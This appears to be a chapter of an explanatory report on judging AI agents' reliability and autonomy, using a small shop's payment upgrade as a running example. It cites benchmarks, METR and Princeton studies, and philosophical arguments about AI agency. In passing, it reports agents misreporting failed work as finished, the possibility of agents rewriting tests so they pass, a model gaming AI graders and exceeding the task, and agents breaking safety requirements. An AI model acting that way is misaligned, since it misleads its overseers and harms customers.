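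*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the index of the same name a month after GDPval. The index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. It uses complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, graphic design, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the standard as work that a paying client would accept.

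| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| The work | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 whole projects in 23 freelance fields |
| Who judges it | Professionals from the same occupation | Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety |
| What counts as success | Work at least as good as the expert's | Work at least as good as the paid professional's |
| Best score at launch | 47% (September 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) |
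| Later score | 70.9% (December 2025) | 16.1% (July 2026) |

CoinGeek reported that the launch score for GDPval came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, while OpenAI's own GPT-5 won or drew in 38.8% of tasks. The 70.9% came from GPT-5.2 and is nearly a year old, so the best agents of late 2026 may well do better. On the Remote Labor Index, The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, about twice Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%. The previous leader had scored 4.17%.

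The gap most likely comes from differences in the work itself. The age of the models can't explain it, because the two launch scores are about a month apart and one is nearly twenty times the other. The definition of success can't explain much of it either, since success on both tests means producing work at least as good as a professional's.

The projects in the Remote Labor Index average 25 hours of professional work each and total over 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. A client who commissions an animated advertisement may reject the whole thing if the script, the animation or the sound isn't good. If a project had five parts and an agent had an independent 70% chance of getting each one right, it would get all five right only 17% of the time. The closeness to 16.1% is a coincidence, but the example shows that an agent that is good at the parts can still be poor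 at the whole. The same problem applies to the eight-hour payment upgrade, which has seven parts.

The kind of product matters too. To judge an animation or a piece of audio, an agent has to watch or listen to it. If the agent can't watch or listen well, it has nothing like the failed test that led the shop's agent to the release notes.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect agents to become more useful as their scores on both tests rise. They also warn that the tasks in both are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that an agent could take over a whole occupation. A client who hires a freelancer has to write down most of what the job requires for a stranger to do it, while inside a firm much of that information may exist only in the engineer's head.

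### Open-ended research questions

For some jobs, nobody knows yet what the finished product should look like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on such work using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who wrote them listed the main questions each paper addressed. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer those questions and write their own papers, which the same researchers reviewed. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online.

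The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made no substantial progress on the questions. The authors rejected both papers.

The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why, and reported its findings in the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course again. When they reviewed their own drafts, they found many of the faults that the authors later objected to, but responded mostly by adding caveats. Both runs ended hours before the deadline with less than half the budget for model use spent, although the instructions encouraged the agents to use the time and money they had.

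Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approach to the same question, so they may have been harder on the agents than a neutral reader. Blind review would have removed any bias from knowing who wrote the papers, but probably not any bias from the reviewers' own work. But some of the evidence, such as the unspent budget and the ignored instructions, comes from the logs and doesn't depend on the reviewers' taste.

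The success with the engineering matters just as much to the firm. A job like the payment upgrade is nearly all engineering, and by July 2026 agents could keep up that sort of work for days. If the engineer instead asked an agent to find out why customers abandon the checkout page, the task would be closer to the research questions.

### A test with thirty past jobs

None of these studies used the firm's own code or standards. To test an agent on both, the firm can give it jobs that the firm has already completed and see whether the people who requested them would have accepted the agent's work.

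Thirty jobs are enough to learn something. The engineer should choose them by a simple rule, such as using the last thirty that took her between one hour and two days, because if she picks them by hand she may favour the ones she expects the agent to handle well. For each job, she restores a copy of the shop's software as it was on the day she began, and removes the later history so that the agent can't look up her solution. She then gives the agent the request in its original words, even if they were vague. If she rewrites them with hindsight, she will be testing the agent on better instructions than it will get in practice.

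The owner of each job, the person who asked for it, then judges the results. This might be the bookkeeper who wanted a monthly tax report or the warehouse manager who wanted new packing slips. The owner sees the agent's version and the engineer's version in random order, without names, and says whether they would accept each one as it is. The engineer shouldn't judge, because she would recognise her own work. If the result is mostly code that the owner never sees, the firm could pay an outside programmer to review both versions.

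If the owners also judge the engineer's versions, the firm can compare the agent with her. Suppose they accept 21 of the agent's 30 results and 26 of the engineer's 30. The agent's acceptance rate is then 30 percentage points below perfect, but only 17 points below hers.

With 21 successes in 30, the agent's success rate is 70%. Another thirty jobs would probably have given a different number, so the firm also needs a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, calculates it from the observed rate p and the number of jobs n:

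(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.7 and n = 30, the interval runs from about 52% to 83%. The firm can therefore be fairly sure that the agent succeeds at more than half of such jobs but well under nine in ten. It can't tell whether the agent fails at one job in five or nearly one in two. With 70 successes in 100 jobs, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 78%, but a firm with one engineer may not have a hundred suitable jobs.

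Looking at which jobs failed is often more informative. Suppose half of the thirty jobs had good automated tests, and the agent succeeded at 14 of those 15 but only 7 of the other 15. The confidence intervals would be about 70% to 99% for the tested jobs and 25% to 70% for the rest. They are wide but barely touch, which is a good reason to write tests before handing over more work.

The interval only accounts for luck in which jobs were among the thirty. It doesn't account for a new version of the model, or for future jobs that differ from past ones, as the payment upgrade may. If only three of the thirty jobs had involved payments and the agent had succeeded at all three, the interval for payment jobs would still run from 44% to 100%.

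## Judging whether an agent is reliable enough to be left alone

In the example of the thirty past jobs, the owners accepted 70% of the agent's results. The engineer could work with that rate if she looked at every result before using it. But if she wants to start a job on Friday evening and go home, she also needs to know whether the agent would succeed again at a job it has done once, and whether it would report a failure.

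### Once in three attempts, or three times out of three

Suppose the agent succeeds at a certain job with probability p each time, independently of its other attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k attempts succeed, called pass^k, is

p^k

If an agent has a 70% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) is 97%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 34%. Pass@k suits an engineer who can try several versions of a program and keep one that works. Pass^k suits work like customer service, where everyone who makes the same request should get the same correct treatment. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for that reason. *Claw-Eval* (2026) treats a large gap between pass@k and pass^k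 as a sign that a model can do a task but can't do it consistently.

In practice p is unknown, so evaluators run each task n times and count the successes, c. *τ-bench* estimates pass^k by dividing the number of ways to choose k of the c successful runs by the number of ways to choose k of all n runs. With four successes in five runs and k = 3, that is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, but with so few runs, cubing gives too high an answer on average.

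An agent's average success rate can mislead, because two agents with the same average can differ in how reliably they repeat a task. Imagine an agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds 40% of the time at the other half. Its average is 70%, but it would pass only 53% of its tasks three times in a row, made up of the 50% it always passes and about 3% from the other half. A second agent that always succeeds at 70% of its tasks and always fails the rest has the same average, but would pass 70% three times in a row. The engineer could find out which jobs to trust the second agent with by having it do each of her thirty past jobs three times. For unfamiliar jobs, the average is still the right guide. If she picked three different jobs at random, either agent would have a 34% chance of succeeding at all three.

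Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded at 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single attempt, but at only 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, eight successes in a row would have occurred only 2% of the time, so a good part of the failure was concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-4o is an old model, but METR's data show the same pattern, with repeated runs of a task usually all succeeding or all failing. In a preprint that Zhao (2026) cites in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Merlet Echavarría estimated from these data that the 50% horizon for four successes in a row is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, which would reduce a 12-hour horizon to about 5 hours.

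### A constant rate of failure

METR's curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer, but doesn't explain it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon, h, is its half-life:

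chance of success at a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks will complete only a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to succeed on both days.

This pattern would arise if a long task were a chain of small steps and failing any step ruined the whole task. In the payment upgrade, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have a 94% chance of getting through each hour of work and a 63% chance of getting through all eight hours.

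Under this model, the horizon at any other success rate q is h × ln q / ln 0.5. A 12-hour horizon at 50% becomes about 3 hours 52 minutes at 80%, about 10 minutes at 99%, and about one minute at 99.9%.

Ord thought this fitted METR's first data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. He changed his mind in February 2026 after seeing METR's data fitted with a Weibull distribution, a survival curve with an extra "shape" parameter that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. The rate is constant if the shape is 1 and falls if the shape is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that the shape was below 1 for every model, and typically about 0.6.

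For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the three curves predict:

| | Constant failure rate | Weibull, shape 0.6 | METR's curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the eight-hour upgrade | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| 80% horizon | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 99% horizon | 10 min | 37 seconds | 3½ min |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, though Ord leans towards the Weibull as more plausible in advance. The two give nearly the same result for the upgrade, but in Ord's comparison their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twenty, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

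He may also have abandoned the constant failure rate too soon. Zhao shows that one can't tell from a curve of success against task length whether the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate, high for some and low for others. Nearly all the successes on long tasks will then come from those with low rates, so overall success falls more slowly with length than it would with a single constant rate, even though the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task.

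Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a four-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of an eight-hour task. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling failure rate. For the five models with the longest horizons in the older of METR's two data releases, the evidence suggested a rising rate, as if mistakes compounded. In the newer release, the result was weaker, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. The paper is a preprint by one author, who had AI assistants do much of the mathematics, and its assumptions can't be verified with METR's data. How the failure rate changes during a task is still an open question.

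The engineer therefore can't work out from any curve which jobs the agent will get right 99 times in 100. She can't easily work it out from her own records either, because even an agent that never failed would have to complete about 300 jobs before she could be 95% confident that its success rate was at least 99%.

### How often people fail

People don't reach 99% on such work either. On Ord's reading of METR's results, human testers completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. In the later Weibull fit, the shape parameter for humans was 0.37, which implies that people do better than agents with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

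One possible reason is that people are better at noticing and repairing their earlier mistakes. Another is that METR's testers differed in ability. Even if each person failed at a constant rate, the group's success rate would fall more slowly as tasks got longer, because the best testers would account for most of the successes on long tasks. METR's testers also didn't know the tasks beforehand, so their failures are weak evidence of how often an engineer fails with code she knows well.

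The firm's own test gives a fairer comparison. In that example, the owners accepted 26 of the engineer's 30 results, or 87%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 95%. It would be inconsistent to reject the agent for missing a standard that the engineer doesn't meet either.

### Princeton's measurements of reliability

A success rate leaves out much of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. The Princeton paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on those fields to distinguish four properties. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request. Predictability is whether its confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

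They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. They left out another 24 airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each agent did every task five times. The team also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed data formats, and asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing.

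Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The newest models broke fewer rules, but for all models on τ-bench the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is the mistake the shop needs to avoid.

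According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to the final version of the study, all clearly more accurate than earlier models. On the GAIA benchmark, though, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy and 0.61 consistency on GAIA, compared with 79.5% and 0.84 on τ-bench. The team also closed several loopholes that let agents find GAIA's answers in an accessible file or on websites that had copied them.

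The final version also corrects the formula for consistent outcomes, which had given zero to every task with mixed results. The new formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. In five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

An agent that fails a task in all five runs also scores 1 for outcome consistency. In the GAIA results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both score 0.84 on this measure. A firm that wants to leave an agent alone needs it to succeed consistently, so pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds in all k runs, is the better number for its decision.

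The comparison between reliability and accuracy also depends on the scale. Overall reliability on the tracker runs from 0.69 for the worst agent to 0.87 for the best. The best agent's shortfall from a perfect score is less than half the worst agent's, even though the difference between their scores looks small. The finding that two of the newest models were no more reliable than the ones they replaced is stronger evidence, because it compares scores on the same scale.

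### Failures that the agent doesn't report

The engineer loses some time on Monday if the agent reports that it couldn't convert the refunds, but customers lose money if it reports that it has finished when it hasn't. So she needs to know what share of its "finished" reports are true. Suppose it succeeds at 70 jobs in 100. If it reports 20 of the 30 failures, it will report the other 80 jobs as finished, and one in eight of those reports will be false. If it reports none of the failures, 30 of its 100 "finished" reports will be false.

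Some of OpenAI's researchers had encountered assignments that looked complete but contained mistakes. Toloka's *agents don't have a capability problem. they have a comprehension problem* makes the stronger claim that, on routine business tasks, failing agents reported success just as successful ones did. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so its claim needs independent confirmation.

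Rabanser and colleagues measured something close to this, how confident agents said they were after a task. They separate calibration from discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence after successes than after failures. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the engineer can't use that figure to decide which jobs to check.

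Calibration has improved greatly. On the Princeton tracker, the worst agent's confidence was off by an average of 64 percentage points, and the best agent's by 7.

The results for discrimination are less encouraging. The team measured it as the chance that a randomly chosen success had received more confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 72% on the airline tasks, according to Princeton's *taubench airline* page. On GAIA, scores ranged from 57% to 80%, and the most accurate agent scored lowest. For most models on τ-bench, setting aside the answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random. The engineer may be able to estimate from an agent's confidence roughly how many of its jobs went wrong, but can't reliably use it to identify which ones.

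### Whether retries and automatic checks can replace a person

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more an agent does without a person, the more reliable it needs to be. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, because someone reviews its work before it takes effect. They consider the same agent unacceptable when it works without that review.

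One could object that engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts. If the agent succeeds at a job 70% of the time, the firm can let it try three times and have a program test each result. The formula for pass@k gives a 97% chance that at least one result will be good, and nobody has to watch the agent work.

The 97% figure holds only if every job has the same 70% chance of success and one failure doesn't make the next more likely. The agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and succeeds 40% of the time at the others would reach only 89% in three attempts. The agent that never succeeds at three tasks in ten would stay at 70% however often it tried. The many unanimous runs in METR's data suggest that real agents lose much of the benefit of retrying for the same reason. Toloka reports that a retry usually produced the same wrong answer. It also reports that models from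 rival companies failed the same tasks in the same way, so switching models may not help much either.

The checking program also has to be sound. Suppose it accepts all correct work and a fraction f of incorrect work, and the agent keeps trying until the program accepts something. The chance that the accepted result is correct is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so further attempts can't raise the share of accepted results that are correct. With p = 0.7 and a program that lets through one wrong result in five, that share is 92%. On a harder job, with p = 0.1, it is only 36%. If the program lets through just one wrong result in a hundred, the figures rise to 99.6% and 92%. *Inference Scaling fLaws*, a paper by Princeton's *SAgE* group, covers these limits on repeated sampling with imperfect checks. Cheating makes the problem worse, since an agent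 that can rewrite the tests can make them accept almost anything.

The time spent checking matters too. If the engineer can reliably check an attempt only by reading the code for two hours, checking three attempts takes six hours, which is most of the time she would have needed to do the upgrade herself.

So the reply is right about work that a program can check reliably and with little effort, such as converting the card charges. The tests run without her and catch a charge of 20 cents for a €20 order, so the agent can keep trying all night.

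The shop has no test for partial refunds, so a mistake there always gets through. This means that f is 1 and thirty attempts are no better than one. An hour spent writing the missing tests would make retries useful for refunds too, provided that someone who knows how refunds should work has read the tests. A person still has to decide what the program must check, but she can do that before she goes home.

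The agent can't release the change to the live shop three times and keep the best result, because the first attempt already charges real customers. A program could undo the release when payments start to fail, which would limit the damage from faults that appear within minutes. It wouldn't catch a partial refund for the wrong amount that went through without an error and went unnoticed until the customer complained several days later.

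## Judging how far an agent can decide for itself

If the engineer starts the payment upgrade on Friday evening and goes home, the agent may have to make a decision as well as write the code. If refunds on old orders turn out to need the old version of the library, the agent must choose whether to keep both versions, convert the orders or wait for her. An agent that programs reliably could still choose badly. To judge how far it can decide for itself, she needs to know whether it can plan its own steps, judge the quality of work without quick feedback, recognise when to stop or ask, and choose between conflicting goals.

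### Planning its own steps

Current agents plan well when the goal is clear and feedback is quick. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* managed the engineering without help, but they were much worse at rethinking a whole plan. Such an agent might try six ways to get a refund test to pass without considering whether the old orders need the new library.

Personal errands are a harder test of planning because the information is scattered and the agent isn't told which parts matter. ShellBench, a benchmark described in UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, gives agents multi-step errands that draw on emails, calendars, spreadsheets, receipts and chats. Some of the information is out of date, and some of the messages are phishing attempts. The leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts. GPT-6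 Astra scored highest, but across three identical runs it succeeded every time on fewer than half of the tasks.

Some of these failures probably came from misreading a document, so the score doesn't measure planning alone. It also depends on the harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. The choice of model generally mattered more than the harness, but the harness mattered more for stronger models than for weaker ones. An engineer who wants to know how well an agent plans should therefore test the model in the harness she intends to use.

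### Judging quality without quick feedback

A test catches a mistake in the agent's card-charging code within seconds. If the agent redesigns the checkout page, the firm has to wait weeks to see whether customers buy more, and even then a holiday sale may be the reason for any increase.

Training is one likely reason agents perform differently on these two kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for attempts that succeed, so they need a way to score each attempt. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that this kind of training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers find it harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction.

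Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this second kind in METR's November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's. Both tasks resemble the parts of AI research that involve deciding which experiments are worth running and whether an argument supports its conclusion.

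METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded arguments less well than people did. But METR's ratings of the models at designing evaluations, as quoted by Newsroom America, rose from "clearly below the bar" for those of a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. Press accounts have been unclear about this. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says in its summary that no model had cleared the bar, but in the article itself that Opus 5.5 was borderline above it.

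The two findings are compatible if a design can clear the bar without being useful. It might, for example, be good enough to discuss at a meeting but not good enough to run. If so, a manager who heard only that no design was useful would miss a year's progress, and one who heard only "borderline above the bar" might expect designs that METR would use.

Agents still do much better on work that can be checked. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks from the same update that take a person about a working week. Task length evidently isn't what makes the judgement tests hard.

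It is less clear how far the tests show that agents are worse than people. Researchers also reject many of their colleagues' ideas, so the failed designs don't by themselves show that the models are worse than a human researcher. The grading test does compare models with people, but any such test needs a standard for a good grade. If people with the same training as the human graders set that standard, some of the humans' lead may reflect shared taste. Faisal also notes that METR had only a few judgement tasks. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks "are much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Princeton study of reliability, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that the models fell short.

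Poor judgement also limits what an agent can gain from trying again. Suppose one in ten of its checkout page designs is good, and it keeps producing designs until it approves of one. If it approves of every good design but also half the bad ones, it will settle on a good design only 18% of the time. The calculation is the same as for a faulty checking program, except that here the agent is the checker, and the engineer can't fix it by spending an hour on tests.

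### Knowing when to stop or ask

An agent that can't judge its own work can ask someone who can. It should ask when the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the cost of a wrong guess, is greater than the cost of asking. Suppose an interruption costs the firm €25 of the engineer's time. If the wrong choice about the old orders would cost €500 to repair, the agent should ask whenever it has more than a 5% chance of choosing wrongly. It should never ask what to name a file that she could rename for €2.

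An agent needs two estimates to apply the rule. The first is the chance that it is wrong, and Princeton's results show that agents are still poor at telling which of their jobs have failed. If the agent makes twenty choices during the upgrade, gets two wrong and asks about five at random, it will catch an average of 0.5 mistakes. If it could tell exactly which choices were wrong, it could catch both mistakes by asking only twice.

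ShellBench provides some evidence for the second estimate, how much harm a mistake would do. In one task described by UA.News, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts. In another, involving laptop handover records, they failed to recognise and hide a confidential token in 18.6% of attempts. Across the whole benchmark, agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts. About 10% of the attempts that produced broadly the right result also broke one, which someone checking only the result would have missed.

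More capable models don't necessarily have a better sense of where a job ends. In November, the blogger thezvi complained in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve very hard problems but struggled to tell what the user wanted. It often went beyond the task, and it seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user meant. This is one commentator's summary of mostly negative feedback, not a measurement. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded at the launch that the company had "more work ahead" to make the models pleasant to work with.

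An agent can also stop too soon, as the agents working on the NeurIPS questions did. An engineer who made her agent more cautious might get fewer wrong refunds but more half-finished upgrades. She would want it to be cautious with customers' money and persistent with the tests, and it can do both only if it can tell the two situations apart.

### Choosing between goals

An agent can only weigh two goals against each other if it notices both. In one ShellBench task, someone has to pick up a child from school, and UA.News reports that agents failed to take this into account in 79.5% of attempts. A parent would rarely need reminding, but an agent has to find the right message or calendar entry and realise that it matters to the task. The figure comes from a single task, so it isn't a general rate, but it suggests that many bad choices between goals happen because the agent overlooked one of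 them.

In the upgrade, both goals are easy to see. The engineer wants the new library in place by Monday, and the bookkeeper wants accurate records of old orders. But the agent can't tell from the code how much extra maintenance the firm would accept to protect those records. The engineer knows, perhaps because she remembers last year's tax inspection. The agent can make a sensible guess from what most firms want, and on a common question like this the guess may be good, though it will be worse if the firm is unusual.

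An agent could also decide which goals to pursue. OpenAI described people as "still central to AI development" in November, and its researchers credited people with most of the ideas behind its recent models. The best evidence about who decides what in a company that uses many agents comes from Anthropic.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how far it had automated its own AI research and development. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" refers to a level that Anthropic labels AL4, at which Claude works under human supervision and doesn't necessarily set the direction. In the shop, an agent that ran the whole upgrade while the engineer supervised would be leading the work in roughly this sense, even though she had chosen the job.

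Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. The models rated only 1% of the work in February as led by Claude, so they can't have often misclassified assisted work that month. But later agents may describe their work more confidently, which may lead the rating models to overrate their contribution. To check, people could rate a random sample of a few hundred pieces of work from both months.

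Extending the trend is also risky. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The endpoints alone are consistent with very different forecasts. If the share keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it will pass half in February 2027 and reach 100% a year later. If it follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, it would pass half in October 2026 and reach 90% by February 2027. Neither curve accounts for the remaining work being harder to hand over, as METR's judgement tests suggest some of it will be.

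In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, and internal surveys, and they conducted about 15 interviews.

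METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

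Such an acceleration could happen whether AI makes all of the choices or none of them. According to the assessment quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research "primarily via AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions". METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

A rough calculation supports what the staff said. Suppose the 26% of the work that Claude led took people no time, and they did the other 74% at their old pace. Work would then go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, its share would make work about 1.8 times as fast. Most of AI's contribution would therefore have to come from helping people with work they still led. The calculation treats shares of work as shares of time and ignores the two months between the figures, but the gap between 1.35 and 1.8 is wide enough that the conclusion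 should hold despite a good deal of error.

The acceleration itself is also less certain than the headline suggests. METR pointed out that the index covers work that is easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the index could understate future progress if automating more research tasks speeds it up further. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had given them little thought and one person working faster doesn't mean the company speeds up by the same amount.

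Readers also have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this was to protect information that could help its competitors. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence. According to Rodriguez's podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

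Anthropic set a threshold for when AI enables two years of progress in one, and in August it reported that its models hadn't reached it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read METR's report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If she is right, a company can double its pace of progress while people still make most of the important choices, so the speed of research is a poor guide to how much an agent can decide for itself.

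### What would make a decision the agent's own

Even an agent that did well on all four questions might only be carrying out other people's purposes. When it keeps both versions of the library, one could say that the agent decided, or that the decision belonged to the engineer who started it and the company that trained it. Philosophers disagree about what would settle this. Their answers also affect whether responsibility could ever pass to an agent, though an agent could make a decision of its own and still not be the right one to blame.

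List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets out three conditions that a system must meet to have free will. It must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. List tests for these conditions by asking whether people have to view the system in this way to explain and predict its behaviour.

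The best argument for this test is that people already apply it to one another. Economists explain what people buy by their preferences and options, not by the firing of neurons, and courts distinguish a planned crime from an injury caused by a sleepwalker. People still treat preferences as real, even though neurons underlie them. List argues that an AI system can likewise be a mechanism at one level and an agent at another. The engineer could have a record of every number the model computed and still not understand why it kept both versions. She would understand much better if she knew that the agent believed old refunds depended on the old library and was trying to keep them working.

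She could test this explanation. Suppose she gives the agent the same choice twenty times, wording the request differently each time, and it keeps both versions in nineteen. She then tells it that the old orders are no longer refundable, and it drops the old version every time. A stable goal and a belief about refunds would explain these results, and changing the belief would have changed the action, as List's third condition requires. If the agent chose differently whenever she replaced "update" with "upgrade", the explanation would fail.

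Critics argue that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different prompts because it has no stable beliefs and only produces text that suits the input. List agrees with the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann that whether AI systems have beliefs is largely an empirical question. A model could develop an accurate internal picture of the world in training because that helps it predict text. The Princeton finding that some agents did noticeably worse when someone reworded the request is evidence against stable beliefs in those agents, but not in agents generally.

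List's test may be too easy to pass. A chess program may have free will by his standard, because the simplest way to predict its moves is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. List can accept this, because he treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. But passing the test then shows less than the phrase "free will" suggests. It can show that the agent chose to keep both versions without showing that it understood what a lost refund means to a customer.

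### Whether a responsible agent has to be alive

The physiologist Denis Noble and his co-author Raymond Noble would reject List's approach from the start. In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* (2025), they argue that intelligence and agency are different. Books, databases and algorithms can be intelligent and useful without being responsible for anything. Only agents can be responsible, and so far all such agents are biological.

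The Nobles base their argument on how organisms use chance. They argue that a responsible agent has to produce new behaviour that serves its goals and is neither fixed in advance nor random. Living things do this by constraining randomness. When an infection begins, for example, immune cells mutate the genes for their antibodies at a high rate, and the body multiplies the cells whose antibodies bind best. The Nobles see the same pattern at every level, from the channels in a cell's membrane to the way people anticipate one another, and they compare choice in living things to poker rather than chess.

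The Nobles think that adding randomness to an algorithm doesn't reproduce this. Language models already pick many of their words partly at random, which makes their output more varied but doesn't make them agents, just as attaching a die to a pocket calculator wouldn't make it one. The Nobles care whether a system uses chance for its own ends, and they think organisms do this in a way no current algorithm can.

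Yet agents do something similar when they write ten versions of a refund function, partly by chance, and keep the one that passes the tests. The Nobles could reply that agents do this at only one level, whereas organisms do it at many levels at once. They would then need to explain why the number of levels, which plainly matters for biology, should also matter for responsibility. It is hard to see why a bookkeeper should answer for her accounts because of what happens in her cell membranes, when a court would ask whether she knew what she was signing. List rejects the link with unpredictability altogether, and ordinary practice supports him, since people usually trust a colleague with more responsibility as her conduct becomes easier to predict.

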